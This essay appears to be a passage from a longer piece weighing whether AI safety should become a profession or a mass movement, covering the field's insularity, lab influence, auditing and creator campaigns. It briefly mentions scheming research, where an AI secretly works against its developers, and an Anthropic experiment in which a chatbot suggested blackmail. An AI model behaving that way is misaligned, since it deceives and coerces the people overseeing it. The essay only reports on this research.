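Professional standards appeal to people who think AI safety researchers answer mainly to one another. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* explains how this happened. Universities could not afford to train the largest models, academic journals were slow, and for years most academics considered the subject "very fringe". Safety researchers therefore built their own system for training people, funding them and publishing their work. Many of them also live, socialise and fall in love within the same small circle in Berkeley, San Francisco and London.

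The essay gives examples of the harm this does. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the mainstream conferences and "rediscover" methods that already exist. Another group of researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, to the ape language research of 50 years ago, in which hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff that checked papers more for embarrassing implications than for rigour. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so the essay is not an attack by the field's opponents.

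One reader of Transformer replied that most MATS fellows publish at a major conference. The same reader said that Britain's AI Security Institute has sought out academics, and that its £15 million research fund could support only half of the projects the institute wanted to fund. Another reader thought most of the criticism was a few years out of date, since programmes now look for outsiders and BlueDot Impact advertises on LinkedIn. This reader also doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. The essay concedes that peer review in computer science is in poor shape, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT.

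The readers have a good answer to the charge that the field recruits only its friends. Their answer to the charge that nobody independent checks the field's most influential claims is weaker, because the labs still decide which of their findings to release.

### What professional status would gain and lose

The best reason to professionalise AI safety is that it would make outside checks possible. A professional body with its own standards could tell a court or a legislator whether a safety test was competent. Today that judgment depends on whom the legislator happens to trust. Recognised qualifications would also help people who know nobody in the field, because employers would have less vetting to do themselves. Alex Altair, who was choosing members for a new research team, told Transformer that taking someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger.

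The case against professionalization starts with careerism. Once a job is respectable and well paid, it attracts people who would be equally happy in another such job, as some staff at the Lightcone offices had noticed by 2023. These people may do excellent work on a well-defined task, but they are less likely to say that the task is pointless or that their employer should stop what it is doing. A qualification could make this worse if it tested only the skills that are easy to examine.

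Dependence on employers is a more serious worry. Oliver Habryka has argued that the frontier labs' incentives heavily influence the field's mood about how hard alignment is and how well things are going, because more than half of its people "talent-weighted" work there. He means that abler people count for more, but he gave no figures. By McAleese's count, the labs employ only about 18% of technical staff. Replacing his number for the labs with Glass.ai's 373 raises the share to about 43%, and the labs called even that estimate too low, so Habryka could well be right if the labs also hire the best people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he sees a real risk that many in the movement are "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would hurt the companies much.

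Habryka considered two remedies. One was to have no single field of AI safety and let existing disciplines approach the problem in their own terms. He expected them to reason worse but to be much harder for the labs to sway. The other was to give the field journals, membership, courts or similar institutions, so that its members could decide deliberately what they believed and whom they trusted. This second remedy is close to making AI safety a profession, but it would work only if the profession were independent of the largest employers. Audits under SB 315 are an unpromising start, since each developer hires its own auditor.

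Licensing auditors before anyone else makes sense, because other people have to rely on an auditor's word and an auditor's duties are definite enough to write down. Nobody yet knows the right way to align a system more capable than people, so a licence for that research would mostly show that the holder agrees with the examiners.

### The case for a mass movement

Some advocates would rather recruit the public than credentialed experts. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that AI companies will always have more money and political influence than the movement has alone, so it needs allies who can vote, strike or stop buying the product. He expects Congress to pass some law on AI, and says the groups that take part will shape it. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants advocates to approach people through the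 worries they already have, such as their children's safety or nearby data centres. Extinction ranks last among the public's worries about AI, so advocates may need to raise it alongside other concerns to get people to listen.

The protests have been small. One in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men.

Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) is the fullest argument against this plan. Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks movements need simple demands that stay the same for years, and that AI safety has none. A movement built around stopping AI development at the level of GPT-4 would already be useless. Supporters often see a change of demands as a betrayal. Unlike road safety campaigners, who can see deaths fall, they can't see the risk of extinction fall, so they have no shared measure to justify the change.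 Leicht expects people who joined because of jobs, inequality or dislike of technology companies to take over the movement.

He also thinks organisers would undermine the support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to reject a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he believes they did so because the opposition looked genuine. If safety donors had paid to create that opposition, the ban's supporters could have called it fake. He would prefer narrow groups with a cause of their own, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

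Supporters of protest answer that an unpopular group can still help more moderate ones. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, cites Insulate Britain. The public disliked its roadblocks, but home insulation got far more attention, and more moderate groups won policy changes. Leicht accepts that this can happen when people see the unpopular and moderate groups as clearly separate, but he doubts they will when the same donors fund both.

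Events since then have given each side some support. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and an OpenAI executive blamed "doomers" for the attack, although PauseAI condemned it without reservation. Leicht had predicted this kind of guilt by association. But the Pentagon's attack on effective altruism that September suggests avoiding mass movements did not protect the field either.

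### Paying for attention

AI safety groups put money into public campaigns in 2026. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on people who make videos and posts about AI safety, and had funded 30 projects, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That is $1.2 million a year, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025. ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. The sponsorship bought ControlAI a larger audience, but the show's host, Hank Green, leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone.

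Creators also learn what audiences reward. Drew Spartz gave an example at an event for the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for creators like him. He said his video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's paper. The video then reached 10 million views.

ControlAI also contacts politicians directly, mostly by cold email. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them backed its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation. People had advised it to talk about current issues instead. The result is good evidence that politicians will listen to blunt warnings about extinction, but weaker evidence that they will legislate, since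 signing a statement takes little effort or political risk.

### What each course asks of recruiters

The profession should recruit people whom current fellowships seldom attract, such as accountants, lawyers, safety engineers and civil servants who like rules. They need enough technical training to notice when a company's tests are weak. They also need other work to go to if they lose a client by saying so, which means donors or governments may have to pay for some auditing jobs.

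Someone recruiting for a movement needs organisers, parents, trade unionists and creators whom their communities trust, and has to give up much of the control over what they say. The Center for AI Safety struggled with this when it hired Sherman to lead its public engagement. It parted with him little more than two weeks later, after recordings surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the words.

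One person can't easily be both a campaigner and an auditor, because a campaigner has to take sides and an auditor has to look impartial. California's ban on relationships that could impair an auditor's judgement is broad enough that a company might try to use it against someone who had marched outside its offices. Programmes that train both should tell trainees about this conflict at the start.
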